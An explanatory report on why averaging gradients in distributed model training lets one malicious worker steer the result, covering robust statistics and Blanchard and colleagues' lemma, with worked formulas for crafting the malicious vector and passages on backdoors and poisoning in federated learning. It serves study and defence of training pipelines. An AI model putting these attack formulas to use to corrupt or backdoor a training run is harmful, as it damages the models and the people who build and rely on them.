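# Why averaging gradients in distributed training is vulnerable to a single malicious worker

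## How many machines train one model by averaging their gradients

Distributed training uses many machines at once to train one machine-learning model. In its standard form, data-parallel training, every machine holds the same copy of the model and uses its own share of the data to compute a gradient, which indicates how the model should change. The machines average their gradients and all apply the result. This works only if every machine reports correctly. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a single machine able to report anything can make the average take any value.

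### Stochastic gradient descent

A trained model consists of a long list of numbers x, called its parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. In a large language model, x often has billions or trillions of entries. A loss function Q measures how badly the model does with a given x. Roughly, a language model's loss is high when the model gave little probability to the words that came next. Training is the search for an x that makes Q(x) small.

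The gradient of the loss, ∇Q(x), is a vector with one number per parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A small step the opposite way therefore lowers the loss, and training consists of a great many such steps:

x_new = x − η·F

Here F is the best available estimate of the gradient, and η, the learning rate, scales the step. Take a toy model with one parameter and the loss Q(x) = (x − 3)². At x = 5 the gradient is 2·(5 − 3) = 4. With η = 0.1 the new parameter is 5 − 0.4 = 4.6, and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. Real runs take the same kind of step at a very different scale. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter language model with a peak learning rate of 0.00008, on a schedule of 1,200,000 steps. (Meta used AdamW, a refinement of the plain formula that rescales the gradient before subtracting it.)

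The trainer has to estimate the gradient because nobody can compute the true one. The true gradient is that of the average loss over every input the model might meet. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) calls this average the expected risk, and computing it would take complete knowledge of the distribution the data come from. So the trainer draws a batch of examples at random, computes the gradient of the average loss on that batch, and uses it to update the model. Each batch gradient is noisy, but over many possible draws it averages out to the true gradient, so statisticians call it an unbiased estimate. The method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) because the batches are drawn at random.

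### Splitting the batch among workers

A bigger batch gives a less noisy gradient, but one chip can hold only a limited amount of data at a time. *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives an example using a version of GPT-2, a language model that is small by current standards. One GPU (the type of chip that does most of the computation in AI training) could hold 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, where a token is a word or part of one. It therefore needed 16 passes to process a batch of 524,288 tokens before it could update the parameters once. Sixteen GPUs could do those passes at the same time.

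Current batches are much larger than that. The run in *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) used 1,024 GPUs and later 1,536, for about 73 days, and its batches reached about 75 million tokens per step. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes synchronous data-parallel training across several pods of 8,960 chips each, in more than one datacentre. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues at Meta, 2025) puts the largest training jobs at over 100,000 GPUs working synchronously.

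A worker is one machine or participant that computes a gradient and submits it, and n is the number of workers. A worker can consist of many chips. Llama 3 was too large for one GPU, so for part of the run Meta arranged 16,384 GPUs into 128 groups of 128. Each group held one copy of the model split across its chips and computed one gradient, on 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens, so n was 128. In a later stage, with much longer sequences, the same GPUs formed only 8 groups. A run on thousands of chips can therefore have very few workers, and a fault in any chip can affect its whole group's gradient.

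Each round of training goes the same way. All workers start from the same x. Worker i computes a gradient g_i on its own portion of the batch. Then either a central machine (a parameter server) or a direct exchange among the workers (an all-reduce) combines the n vectors into the single vector F, and every copy of the model takes the same step. The function that turns g_1, …, g_n into F is the aggregation rule. The usual one is the mean:

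F = (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_n) / n

### Why the mean is the natural rule

When all workers use batches of the same size, the mean of their gradients is exactly the gradient that a single machine would compute on the pooled batch. If each worker has b examples, its gradient g_i is the sum of the gradients on those examples, divided by b. Averaging the n workers' gradients therefore gives the sum over all n·b examples, divided by n·b, which is the gradient on the pooled batch. This follows from algebra and needs no assumption about the data. A demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) checks it on a small network. Four copies of the model computed gradients on four shards of a batch, and their average matched the whole-batch gradient to within 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ for every parameter, which is rounding error. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial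 Settings*, start from the same identity and add that the average approaches the true gradient as the total number of examples grows.

Unequal batches can make the plain mean of the workers' gradients differ from the gradient pooled over all their examples. If one worker has 30 examples with an average gradient of 1 and another has 10 with an average of 5, the plain mean is 3, while the pooled gradient is (30 + 50)/40 = 2. A milder problem occurs in practice when some examples contribute nothing. *GPG* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, shows that the usual average in PyTorch, a widely used training library, still divides by the full batch size in that case. If half the examples contribute nothing, the result has the right direction but half the correct length. Engineers can correct both problems by using a weighted average.

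The other reason for using the mean is that it reduces random error. Write g_i = ∇Q(x) + e_i, where e_i is worker i's error. Suppose the errors are independent, average to zero, and have an expected squared length of σ², the variance of one worker's gradient. The error of the mean is (e_1 + … + e_n)/n. Its squared length is 1/n² times the sum of n terms ‖e_i‖², each worth σ² in expectation, and cross terms between different workers. The cross terms are zero in expectation because the errors are independent and average to zero. The expected squared error of the mean is therefore n·σ²/n², or σ²/n.

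| Workers n | Variance of the mean | Typical distance from the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | σ² | σ |
| 100 | σ²/100 | σ/10 |
| 10,000 | σ²/10,000 | σ/100 |

Adding workers has diminishing returns. Going from 100 workers to 10,000 takes a hundred times as much computation and cuts the typical error by a factor of ten. Still, the gain is dependable, and averaging takes only one addition per worker and one division.

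Both arguments depend on the assumption that each g_i is a gradient computed correctly on the data assigned to worker i. Taking the mean does not check this, and the server cannot easily check it another way. Blanchard and colleagues point out that having every machine verify the others' work would mean repeating the heavy computation everywhere, which splitting it up was meant to avoid.

### Honest and Byzantine workers

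An honest worker computes its gradient correctly on its assigned data, while a Byzantine worker may send anything, through malice or malfunction. The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) asked how the loyal generals of a Byzantine army can agree on a plan by messenger when some of the generals are traitors. Let f be the number of Byzantine workers among the n workers. The main case here is f = 1.

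The definition covers more than sabotage. The conference version of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) lists software bugs, network delays and biased local data as causes alongside attackers. Biased data fits poorly in that list, because a worker that computes correctly on biased data is honest in the sense above. Its gradient differs from the others only because its data differ. This difference, called heterogeneity, makes it harder to tell an honest worker from a bad one.

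Researchers mostly use the same threat model, a set of assumptions about what a malicious, or Byzantine, worker can and cannot do. A Byzantine worker may submit any vector of the right length, and a different one each round. It knows the aggregation rule and sees what the honest workers have sent before choosing its vector. If there are several Byzantine workers, they may coordinate. Chen and colleagues also let the attacker see all the training data and the server's random choices, and take over a different set of machines each round. The model also covers workers that send nothing, since the server substitutes a default value, which is zero for Blanchard and colleagues and an arbitrary vector for Chen and colleagues.

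The attacker cannot alter the server or whatever procedure computes F, and cannot change the honest workers' data, code or messages. The server does not know which workers are Byzantine. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the server is reliable, and note that replicating it is a known way to remove that single point of failure.

The assumption that the attacker sees every message is deliberately generous, because a defence that holds against such an attacker also holds against one who sees none. But an attack that works only because the attacker first read all the other gradients is little evidence of what a participant who cannot read them could do.

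Data poisoning is a weaker threat. The worker runs the prescribed program, but on training data that someone has corrupted, so whatever it sends is still the gradient of some data set. However, *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoning as another route to a malicious gradient and cites work suggesting that the two attacks are in some respects equivalent.

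This report uses n, f, g_i and η with these meanings throughout, but notation varies between papers. Blanchard and colleagues write V_i for a worker's vector and γ for the learning rate, and Chen and colleagues write m for the number of machines and q for the number of faulty ones.

### What an attacker might want

An attacker might simply want to prevent convergence, so that the parameters never settle anywhere with a low loss. This sabotage is easy to notice because the people running the job watch the loss and will see it climb or fail to fall. They can then go back to a saved copy of the model. The damage is limited to lost time and computing money, unless the attacker is still among the workers when the run resumes.

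Degrading the model is harder to notice, because training finishes and the loss may look ordinary. The finished model is worse than it would have been, perhaps only on data it has not seen before. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) studies training that already uses a more resistant rule than the mean. Earlier work had found that Byzantine workers and data poisoning do similar harm to the loss on the training data. The paper examines how much the trained model depends on any single training example, which limits how much worse it can do on new data than on old. For convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, without misleading dips) and f bad workers out of n, poisoning increases this dependence by an amount of order f/(n − f), while Byzantine workers can increase it by at least order √(f/(n − 2f)). With 4 bad workers out of 10, these are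 about 0.67 and 1.41, before constants. The proof for the Byzantine case needs at least a third of the workers to be bad, so it does not show what one bad worker among hundreds could do.

An attacker's most ambitious aim is to plant a chosen behaviour, often called a backdoor. The model does well on ordinary inputs but does what the attacker chose on inputs that contain some trigger, so ordinary tests tend to miss it. Bareilles and colleagues observe that the malicious update itself is also hard to recognise, because the model has so many parameters and their relation to its behaviour is so complicated.

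An attacker may be able to wreck a run by sending one extremely long vector in almost any direction. To plant a behaviour, the attacker has to know which change to the parameters produces it, get that change into F without causing visible trouble, and have it survive the honest steps that follow. Evidence that one worker can wreck a run therefore doesn't show that it can plant a behaviour.

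## Why a single outlier can move an average any distance

One extremely long vector can wreck a training run because nothing limits how far a single input can move an average. Averages of single numbers have the same weakness, which statisticians had explained by the early 1970s.

If one of n values changes by Δ while the others stay the same, the sum changes by Δ, so the mean changes by Δ/n. Take 100 values, of which 99 are 1 and one is 1,000. Their mean is (99 + 1,000)/100 = 10.99, which is far from all of them, while their median, the middle value when they are sorted, is 1. If the outlier is a million instead, the mean rises to 10,000.99 and the median is still 1. Among 10,000 values, an outlier has to be a hundred times further out to move the mean as far as it would among 100, but the definition of the mean sets no limit on how far out a value can be.

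*Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973) describes an early study that compared how much extra sleep two drugs gave the same ten patients. Nine of the differences lay between 0 and 2.4 hours, and the tenth was 4.6. Many textbooks had reprinted the data as an example of a normal distribution. The mean is 1.58 hours. The middle four values are 1.2, 1.3, 1.3 and 1.4, so the median is 1.30. Without the 4.6, the mean is 1.24, so one patient accounts for about 20 minutes of the average. If the 4.6 had been mistyped as 46, the mean would be 5.72, but the median would still be 1.30.

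### The breakdown point

An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into an estimate, and its breakdown point is the smallest share of the inputs that someone must corrupt to push the estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, give the formula for a finite sample, which they credit to Donoho and Huber (1983):

breakdown point = (1/n) · min{k : sup |T(y) − T(x)| = ∞}

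Here T is the estimator and x is the original sample. The supremum (sup) is the limit on how far the estimate can move over all samples y that differ from x in at most k values. Hampel had introduced the term in his 1968 doctoral thesis and then in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (Hampel, 1971). His own definition applies in the limit of very large samples. In *Discussion of “Breakdown and Groups” by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (Hampel, 2005), he recalls that Hodges's "tolerance of extreme values" (1967) inspired it.

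Changing one of n values by Δ moves their mean by Δ/n. Because Δ can be arbitrarily large, corrupting one value (k = 1) is enough to move the mean any distance. The mean's breakdown point is therefore 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

The median of 100 values lies halfway between the 50th and the 51st in order. If an attacker replaces 49 values with huge numbers, the 51 remaining original values fill the first 51 places, so the median still lies among them. If the attacker replaces 50, a huge number takes the 51st place and the median becomes huge too. The breakdown point is therefore 50/100. For an odd number of values, it is slightly more than half (51/101 for 101 values).

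A trimmed mean discards a fixed share α of the values from each end and averages the rest. With 100 values and α = 10%, it drops the ten lowest and the ten highest. It would therefore drop ten huge values, but an eleventh would enter the average, so the breakdown point is 11/100. The breakdown point approaches α as the sample grows.

Davies and Gather prove that one half is the ceiling for any estimator that shifts along with its data, so that adding 10 to every value adds 10 to the estimate. One of their samples shows why:

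1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ

These could be six values near 1.5, three of which someone raised by λ, or six values near 1.5 + λ, three of which someone lowered by λ. Any estimate is at least about λ/2 away from one of the two possible true values, and λ can be arbitrarily large. Estimators that do not shift with the data can exceed the ceiling on the breakdown point, though sometimes trivially, since a rule that always returns 0 never breaks down. Davies and Gather add that a sensible rule can reach a breakdown point of 1 by using prior knowledge of the range of possible values.

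The breakdown point shows only whether the error has a limit, so an estimator can be far from breaking down and still have a large error. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey’s Contributions to Robust Statistics*, thought that uncritically insisting on a breakdown point near 50% was as foolish as uncritically using a method with one below 5%. The mean of 100 values has a breakdown point of 1%, so by this standard it is a method to use with care.

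### The influence function

Another way to study an estimator is to add one value and see how much the estimate changes. Huber describes a tool for this, the sensitivity curve, which John Tukey proposed around 1970. One computes the estimate from n − 1 values, adds a value x, recomputes it and multiplies the change by n. For the mean, the result is x minus the mean of the other values. Plotted against x, this is a straight line that rises without limit.

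Without the 4.6, the sleep data have nine values, with a mean of 1.24 and a median of 1.30. Adding a tenth value x moves the mean by (x − 1.24)/10, which can be any number, but the median stays between 1.25 and 1.30 whatever x is.

Hampel's influence function applies the same idea to a whole distribution F in place of a particular sample. Mix a tiny share ε of values at the point x into F, and divide the resulting change in the estimate by ε:

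IF(x) = lim_{ε→0} [T((1 − ε)F + ε·δ_x) − T(F)] / ε

Here δ_x is the distribution that puts all its probability at x. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) treats the influence curve as essentially the first derivative of the estimator.

The mixture has mean (1 − ε)μ + εx, where μ is the mean of F. Subtracting μ and dividing by ε gives an influence of x − μ, which grows without limit as x moves away from μ. Now suppose x lies to the right of the median m. The median must then move right until it has passed about ε/2 more of the original distribution. If f(m) is the density of the data at the median, that takes a distance of ε/(2f(m)). The influence is therefore 1/(2f(m)) for every x to the right of the median and −1/(2f(m)) for every x to the left. For normally distributed data with standard deviation σ, this comes to ±1.25σ, however far x is from the median.

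The influence function is exact only for vanishingly small contamination. Hampel's rule of thumb is that linear extrapolation from it stays very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point. If a tenth of a normal sample goes to infinity, the mean also goes to infinity, but the median moves by only 0.14σ, compared with the 0.1 × 1.25σ = 0.125σ predicted by the influence function.

### Squared distances and absolute distances

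The difference between the two estimators comes from what each one minimises. The mean is the number T that makes the sum of squared distances Σ(x_i − T)² as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives

Σ(x_i − T) = 0

If each value pulls on an estimate with a force equal to the distance between them, the mean is the point where the pulls cancel. In the example with 99 ones and one 1,000, the mean is 10.99. The 99 ones each pull down with a force of 9.99, for a total of 989.01, and the outlier pulls up with a force of 1,000 − 10.99 = 989.01. Moving the outlier further away makes it pull harder.

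The median is the estimate T that minimises the sum of absolute distances Σ|x_i − T|. The derivative of each distance is +1 or −1, depending only on which side of T the value lies. These derivatives sum to zero when as many values lie above T as below it, so moving an outlier further out does not change the median.

Huber's 1964 estimator combines the two. A value's pull grows with its distance up to a threshold k and stays at k beyond it. With k = 1.5, the 99 ones and the 1,000 balance where 99·(T − 1) = 1.5, at T ≈ 1.015. Changing the 1,000 to a million does not change this estimate. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved that the breakdown point is 1/2 for any estimator of this kind whose pull is symmetric, never decreases with distance and has an upper limit. In this class, limiting the pull is enough to reach the maximum breakdown point without discarding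 any data.

### Why people use the mean all the same

The mean is more precise than the median on clean, normally distributed data. In large samples, the variance of an estimate is about the average squared influence divided by n. This is σ²/n for the mean, as it was for the workers' gradients. For the median, whose influence is always ±1.25σ, it is (π/2)·σ²/n, or about 1.57·σ²/n. The median's efficiency relative to the mean is the ratio of these variances, 2/π or about 64%, so the median of about 157 values is as precise as the mean of 100.

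| Estimator | Breakdown point with 100 values | Efficiency on normal data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1% | 100% |
| 10% trimmed mean | 11% | about 95% |
| Median | 50% | about 64% |

Under the Gauss–Markov theorem, the mean has the smallest variance of all unbiased estimators that are weighted sums of the observations. This holds for any distribution with finite variance, not just the normal. Hampel argues that considering only weighted sums is far too severe a restriction. It excludes the median and the trimmed mean, which depend on the order of the values. He also points out that Gauss introduced the normal distribution to suit the mean, so the mean's success on normal data is weak evidence that it suits real data.

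### How a little contamination reverses the ranking

In *A Survey of Sampling from Contaminated Distributions* (1960), Tukey examined data that are almost normal. Most values come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and a small share ε comes from one with the same centre and three times the standard deviation. Such a sample can look normal to the eye.

Let s be the standard deviation of the contaminating values. By the formulas above, the variance of the mean, multiplied by n, is (1 − ε) + ε·s², so it grows with the square of s. The variance of the median, multiplied by n, is (π/2)/(1 − ε + ε/s)². It depends only on the density at the centre, which contamination hardly lowers.

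| Share of contaminated values | Their standard deviation | Mean: variance × n | Median: variance × n |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1.00 | 1.57 |
| 1% | 3 | 1.08 | 1.59 |
| 10% | 3 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.99 | 1.60 |
| 1% | 100 | 101 | 1.60 |

When the contaminated data has three times the spread of the rest, as in Tukey's example, the mean loses its whole advantage over the median once a tenth of the data is contaminated. (Hampel describes the mean as already worse at that point, but the formulas give a tie.) With ten times the spread, about 0.6% contamination is enough. A trimmed mean is another remedy besides the median. According to Hampel, trimming 6% at each end keeps more than about 95% of the best possible efficiency over Tukey's whole range, from no contamination to 10%.

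Tukey's most striking result was about measures of spread. The standard deviation squares each value's distance from the mean, while the mean deviation averages the distances. Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014) recount in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference* that the mean deviation is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation on normal data, but becomes more efficient at less than 1% contamination, which surprised most statisticians at the time. Stigler (2010) puts the point where this happens at 0.8%, while Hampel gives Huber's corrected value of 0.18%.

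Contamination on this scale was common in data of the period. Hampel collected estimates of gross errors, such as misread instruments and copying mistakes, from engineering, industry, medicine and seismology, and concluded that 5–10% wrong values seemed to be the rule. Those figures come from hand-collected measurements and don't measure error rates in modern computing hardware. Tukey's model is milder in one respect than a Byzantine worker, which chooses both the size and the direction of what it sends. The bad values in his model scatter evenly around the right centre, so they make the mean noisier without pushing it in any particular direction.

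### Heavy-tailed gradients

Honest data can also produce outliers if their distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that larger values become rarer only slowly. In a normal distribution, the chance of a value more than 10 standard deviations from the mean is about 1 in 10²³. Under a power law, the chance that a value exceeds t is proportional to t^(−a) for some fixed positive a. If a is 1.5 and the smallest possible value is 1, the mean is 3, but one value in a thousand exceeds 100.

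*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 study that found that the lengths of stochastic gradients on language data follow a power law. The 2022 paper's intuitive explanation is that most ways of completing a sentence are rare, so a small sample of text can be very unlike the language as a whole. An honest worker that drew such text could send a much longer vector than the rest. The 2019 study predates current language models, so the size of the effect may be different in today's training runs.

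Heavy tails also weaken the case for averaging. The variance of the mean is σ²/n only if σ² is finite, and it is infinite under a power law with tail exponent a at or below 2. With a = 1.5, the typical error of the mean shrinks like n^(−1/3), so going from 100 values to 10,000 cuts it by a factor of about 4.6, compared with 10 if the variance were finite. When a is above 2, the variance is finite and the σ²/n rule holds.

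Limiting or discarding extreme values can remove information needed for training, because honest workers can produce extreme values too. Hampel warns against using robust estimators to estimate the expected value of something that really does vary widely, such as incomes. The warning applies to training because the true gradient is an expected value. Suppose the gradient for one parameter is 0 on 99 examples out of 100 and −50 on the one example that contains a rare word. The mean is −0.5, so the parameter moves a little at each step and the model gradually learns the word, whereas the median is 0 and would leave the parameter unchanged.

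## The proof that one worker can set the average to any vector

A Byzantine worker can choose the vector it wants the average to equal, then solve for the message that produces it. Blanchard and colleagues proved this in Lemma 1 of their paper for every rule that adds up the workers' vectors with fixed weights, including the mean.

### The lemma and its proof

Let V_1, …, V_n be the vectors that the workers submit, and suppose the server combines them as

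F = λ_1·V_1 + … + λ_n·V_n

where the weights λ_i are fixed numbers and none of them is zero. For the mean, every weight is 1/n. Let U be any vector with one entry per model parameter. According to the lemma, a single Byzantine worker can make F equal U.

To prove it, number the workers so that the Byzantine one comes last. The others send their honest gradients g_1, …, g_{n−1}, and the Byzantine worker sends some vector b. Write S for the honest part of the sum:

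S = λ_1·g_1 + … + λ_{n−1}·g_{n−1}

1. The server computes F = S + λ_n·b.
2. The worker wants F = U, which means λ_n·b = U − S.
3. Since λ_n is not zero, the worker can divide by it: b = (U − S)/λ_n.
4. If the worker sends this b, the server computes S + λ_n·(U − S)/λ_n = S + U − S = U.

For the mean, λ_n is 1/n and S is the sum of the honest gradients divided by n, so the formula becomes

b = n·U − (g_1 + … + g_{n−1})

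The proof assumes nothing about the honest gradients, which may agree closely or point in all directions. Step 3 divides only by the Byzantine worker's weight, but the lemma requires every weight to be non-zero so that it holds whichever worker is Byzantine.

The equation also holds separately for each parameter, so an attacker who can alter only some entries of a vector still controls those entries of the average. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) studies attacks of this kind, in which the attacker changes values in transit and may alter a different worker's vector for each parameter.

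A worker that sets the average in every round controls every parameter update. If it picks the same non-zero U each time and the learning rate is constant, the parameters keep moving in a straight line indefinitely. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that one Byzantine worker can prevent convergence.

The same four steps work for any vectors that the server averages, not only gradients. For example, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) analyses a version of SGD in which each honest worker sends its momentum, a running average of its recent gradients.

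### An example with five workers

Take a model with two parameters and five workers. The four honest workers send (1, 2), (1.2, 1.8), (0.8, 2.2) and (1, 2). These add up to (4, 8), so their mean is (1, 2). The fifth worker wants the average to be U = (−1, −2), the exact opposite. It computes

b = 5·(−1, −2) − (4, 8) = (−9, −18)

The server adds the five vectors to get (4 − 9, 8 − 18) = (−5, −10), then divides by five to get (−1, −2). With a learning rate of 0.1, this average changes the parameters by (+0.1, +0.2), whereas the honest mean would have changed them by (−0.1, −0.2). To a first approximation, this step raises the loss by as much as the honest step would have lowered it.

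The worker could have aimed at other targets:

| Target U | Effect on the step | Vector the fifth worker sends | Its length, relative to the honest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | none | (1, 2) | 1 |
| (0, 0) | the parameters stay where they are | (−4, −8) | 4 |
| (−1, −2) | reversed | (−9, −18) | 9 |
| (100, 0) | long and almost unrelated to the gradient | (496, −8) | about 222 |

### How long the bad vector has to be

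Let h be the mean of the n − 1 honest gradients. The formula for b then becomes b = n·U − (n − 1)·h, which rearranges to

b − h = n·(U − h)

The bad vector b must be n times as far from the honest mean h as the target U is. To reverse the update, the worker sets U = −h and sends b = −(2n − 1)·h.

| Workers n | Length of the vector that reverses the update, relative to the honest mean |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9 |
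| 8 | 15 |
| 128 | 255 |
| 1,000 | 1,999 |

The rows for 8 and 128 workers correspond to the two arrangements of Llama 3's GPUs described earlier. Adding honest workers makes the malicious vector longer, and therefore easier to notice, but there is always a vector that produces the average the attacker wants.

The table compares the bad vector with the honest mean, but a server trying to detect the attacker would compare it with the other workers' individual vectors. Those can be much longer than their mean, because averaging cancels most of the noise. If each worker's noise σ is ten times the length of the true gradient, a typical honest vector is also about ten times as long as the true gradient. With five workers, the vector that reverses the update is less than five times as long as a typical honest one. With 1,000 workers, it is about 209 times as long. The bad vector is therefore much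 harder to detect by its length in a small group of workers with noisy gradients than in a large group.

The lemma does not show that an attack would go unnoticed. A server that only takes the mean does not check individual lengths, but one that does could easily spot a vector 209 times as long as the rest. In federated learning, participants such as phones train on their own private data, and a server averages the changes to their models. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) argue in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that greatly magnified submissions are harder to filter out in this setting than they may seem, because the participants' data differ so much that the system has to accept unusual submissions. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the submissions, so the server has no individual lengths to check.

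An attacker can also send shorter vectors, though this gives it less control. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out that a few machines sending moderate values, which are hard to detect, can still cause a significant loss of performance, and they support this with an experiment. This claim does not follow from the lemma. The lemma also does not establish what one worker can do if the server limits the length of every message, because the vector required in step 3 may exceed the limit.

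### What the worker has to know

The honest gradients appear in the formula for b, so the worker has to know their sum before it sends anything, as the usual threat model allows. A real participant may have to send its vector without seeing anyone else's, and would then need an estimate ĥ of the honest mean. If it sends b = n·U − (n − 1)·ĥ, the average becomes

F = U + ((n − 1)/n)·(h − ĥ)

The average therefore misses the target by slightly less than the error in the estimate.

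The simplest estimate is the gradient the worker would have sent if it were honest. Suppose this is (1.2, 2.2) in the example. The worker then sends 5·(−1, −2) − 4·(1.2, 2.2) = (−9.8, −18.8), and the average is (−1.16, −2.16). This misses the target by 0.16 in each coordinate, but the update is still nearly reversed.

In general, the error variance is σ²/(n − 1) for the honest mean and σ² for the worker's own gradient. The variance of their difference is the sum of these, n·σ²/(n − 1). Multiplying by ((n − 1)/n)² gives an expected squared miss of (1 − 1/n)·σ². The worker typically misses by just under σ, the noise of a single gradient, however many workers there are. If σ is ten times the length of the true gradient, and the target is as long as that gradient, the miss is about ten times as long as the target. The attacker can make the miss smaller relative to the target by choosing a longer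 U, or by computing its own gradient on more data to reduce the noise.

The malicious worker can also estimate the other workers' gradients from the previous round. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, note that every participant receives the shared model at each step. The difference between two successive models is the combined update, so a participant can subtract its own part to get the sum of everyone else's. Melis and colleagues used this sum to infer private facts about other people's training data. The lemma requires the same sum, but for the current round. If the true gradient has hardly changed since the previous round, h and ĥ differ only by the noise of two honest means, and the expected squared miss is 2(n − 1)·σ²/n², or about 2σ²/n. The miss shrinks as the group grows, because the honest mean varies less from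 round to round.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues use an even cruder estimate, zero, because they assume that the other participants' updates roughly cancel out. This assumption becomes more accurate as training converges. Their attacker trains its own model and multiplies that model's difference from the shared model by a factor large enough to offset the averaging, which was 100 in their tests. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that the updates did not cancel in its experiments, so its attack used an adjustable factor of at most the number of participants. In the five-worker example, a zero estimate means sending 5·(−1, −2) = (−5, −10), which makes the average (−0.2, −0.4). The direction is reversed, but the step is only a fifth as long as the attacker intended.

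| Estimate of the honest mean | Typical miss | With n = 5 | With n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its exact value | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The mean from the previous round | σ·√(2(n − 1))/n | 0.57σ | 0.045σ |
| The worker's own gradient | σ·√(1 − 1/n) | 0.89σ | almost σ |
| Zero | (n − 1)/n times the length of h | 0.8 of that length | 0.999 of that length |

A worker that doesn't know what the others are sending can still control the direction of the average if its vector b is long enough. The honest vectors add (n − 1)·h to the sum. If b is ten times as long as that, the average points within 6 degrees of b. In the example, a worker that sends (100, 0) makes the average (20.8, 1.6), which is about 4 degrees off the direction it chose and more than nine times as long as the honest average. An uninformed worker can therefore disrupt training, but it cannot set the average to a chosen vector of ordinary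 length, as the lemma shows a fully informed worker can.

Xie and colleagues tested an attack that needs no information. They simulated 20 workers training a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and replaced six of the 20 gradients with random noise that had a standard deviation of 200 in every coordinate. Training with the plain average failed. Because the test used six bad workers, it is only indirect evidence about what one can do. Six noisy gradients add noise with a standard deviation of 200·√6/20 ≈ 24 to each coordinate of the average, and one adds 200/20 = 10. The noise has no preferred direction, so it can overwhelm the honest gradients but cannot steer the model in a chosen direction.

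Chen and colleagues argue that a server cannot protect itself from the attacker in their model by averaging only a random subset of the vectors, because this attacker can foresee the draw and take over one of the chosen machines. If the subset has k members, the attacker sends k·U minus the sum of the other k − 1 vectors. Random selection does make the attack work less often when the attacker is weaker, controlling one fixed machine and unable to predict the draw. If the server picks 10 of 100 workers each round, the bad worker takes part in about one round in ten. When it does take part, it needs a shorter vector than it would if the server averaged all 100, because only ten vectors enter the average.

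### Why changing the weights does not help

A server could give less weight to a less trusted worker, but that worker could still control the average. Suppose the fifth worker in the example has a weight of 0.04 and the others have 0.24 each. The honest part of the sum is 0.24·(4, 8) = (0.96, 1.92). To bring the sum to (−1, −2), the fifth worker sends (−1.96, −3.92)/0.04 = (−49, −98). This vector is 49 times as long as the honest mean, up from 9 times with equal weights.

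If the weights add up to 1 and the bad worker's weight is λ, that worker can reverse the weighted average of the honest gradients by sending a vector (2 − λ)/λ times as long as that average. At least one of the n workers always has a weight of 1/n or more, so a server that does not know which worker is bad cannot improve on equal weights in the worst case.

Unequal weights can make the attack easier. In the federated algorithm that Melis and colleagues describe, the server weights each participant by the amount of data it has. Suppose the server relies on participants to report this amount. If four honest participants report 100 examples each and a fifth claims to have 1,600, the fifth gets a weight of 0.8. It can then reverse the update by sending (−1.5, −3), which is only 1.5 times as long as the honest mean.

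Blanchard and colleagues remark that the server could cancel the bad worker's influence by setting its weight to zero, but it would first have to find out which worker is bad. The server could instead let the weights depend on the vectors it receives. The lemma does not cover such rules, because in step 3 the worker treats λ_n as a known number while solving for b. If λ_n changes with b, a solution may not exist.

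For example, the server might replace any vector more than three times as long as the median length with the zero vector before averaging. In the five-worker example, the median length is √5 ≈ 2.24, so the limit is about 6.7. The vector (−9, −18) has a length of about 20, so the server replaces it. The worst the fifth worker can do is send (−3, −6), which makes the average (0.2, 0.4). The resulting step is a fifth as long as the honest one but points in the same direction.

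Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, also chooses which vector to use based on the vectors themselves. But a rule the lemma doesn't cover can still be unsafe. Blanchard and colleagues show that a server that picks the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others can withstand one Byzantine worker, but not two that cooperate.

### The objection that the lemma is trivial

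The proof needs only school algebra. A reviewer of Blanchard and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS 2017 called the result "straightforward" once the definition of Byzantine resilience is in place. That definition requires, among other things, that the combined vector have, on average, a positive inner product with the true gradient, meaning that the two point less than 90 degrees apart. A worker that can choose the combined vector can violate this requirement. Statisticians had also known the mean's breakdown point for decades.

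The objection is right about the difficulty of the proof, but the lemma still adds to the older result. It gives the attacker an exact formula for setting the average to a chosen vector, whereas the breakdown point only shows that the error can grow without limit. It also covers every fixed set of weights, so choosing different fixed weights does not prevent the attack. People who built training systems had not acted on the older statistical result. Blanchard and colleagues wrote that distributed machine-learning frameworks had "largely ignored" arbitrary failures, and the reviewer who found the lemma straightforward knew of no earlier paper that had looked at distributed learning in this way.

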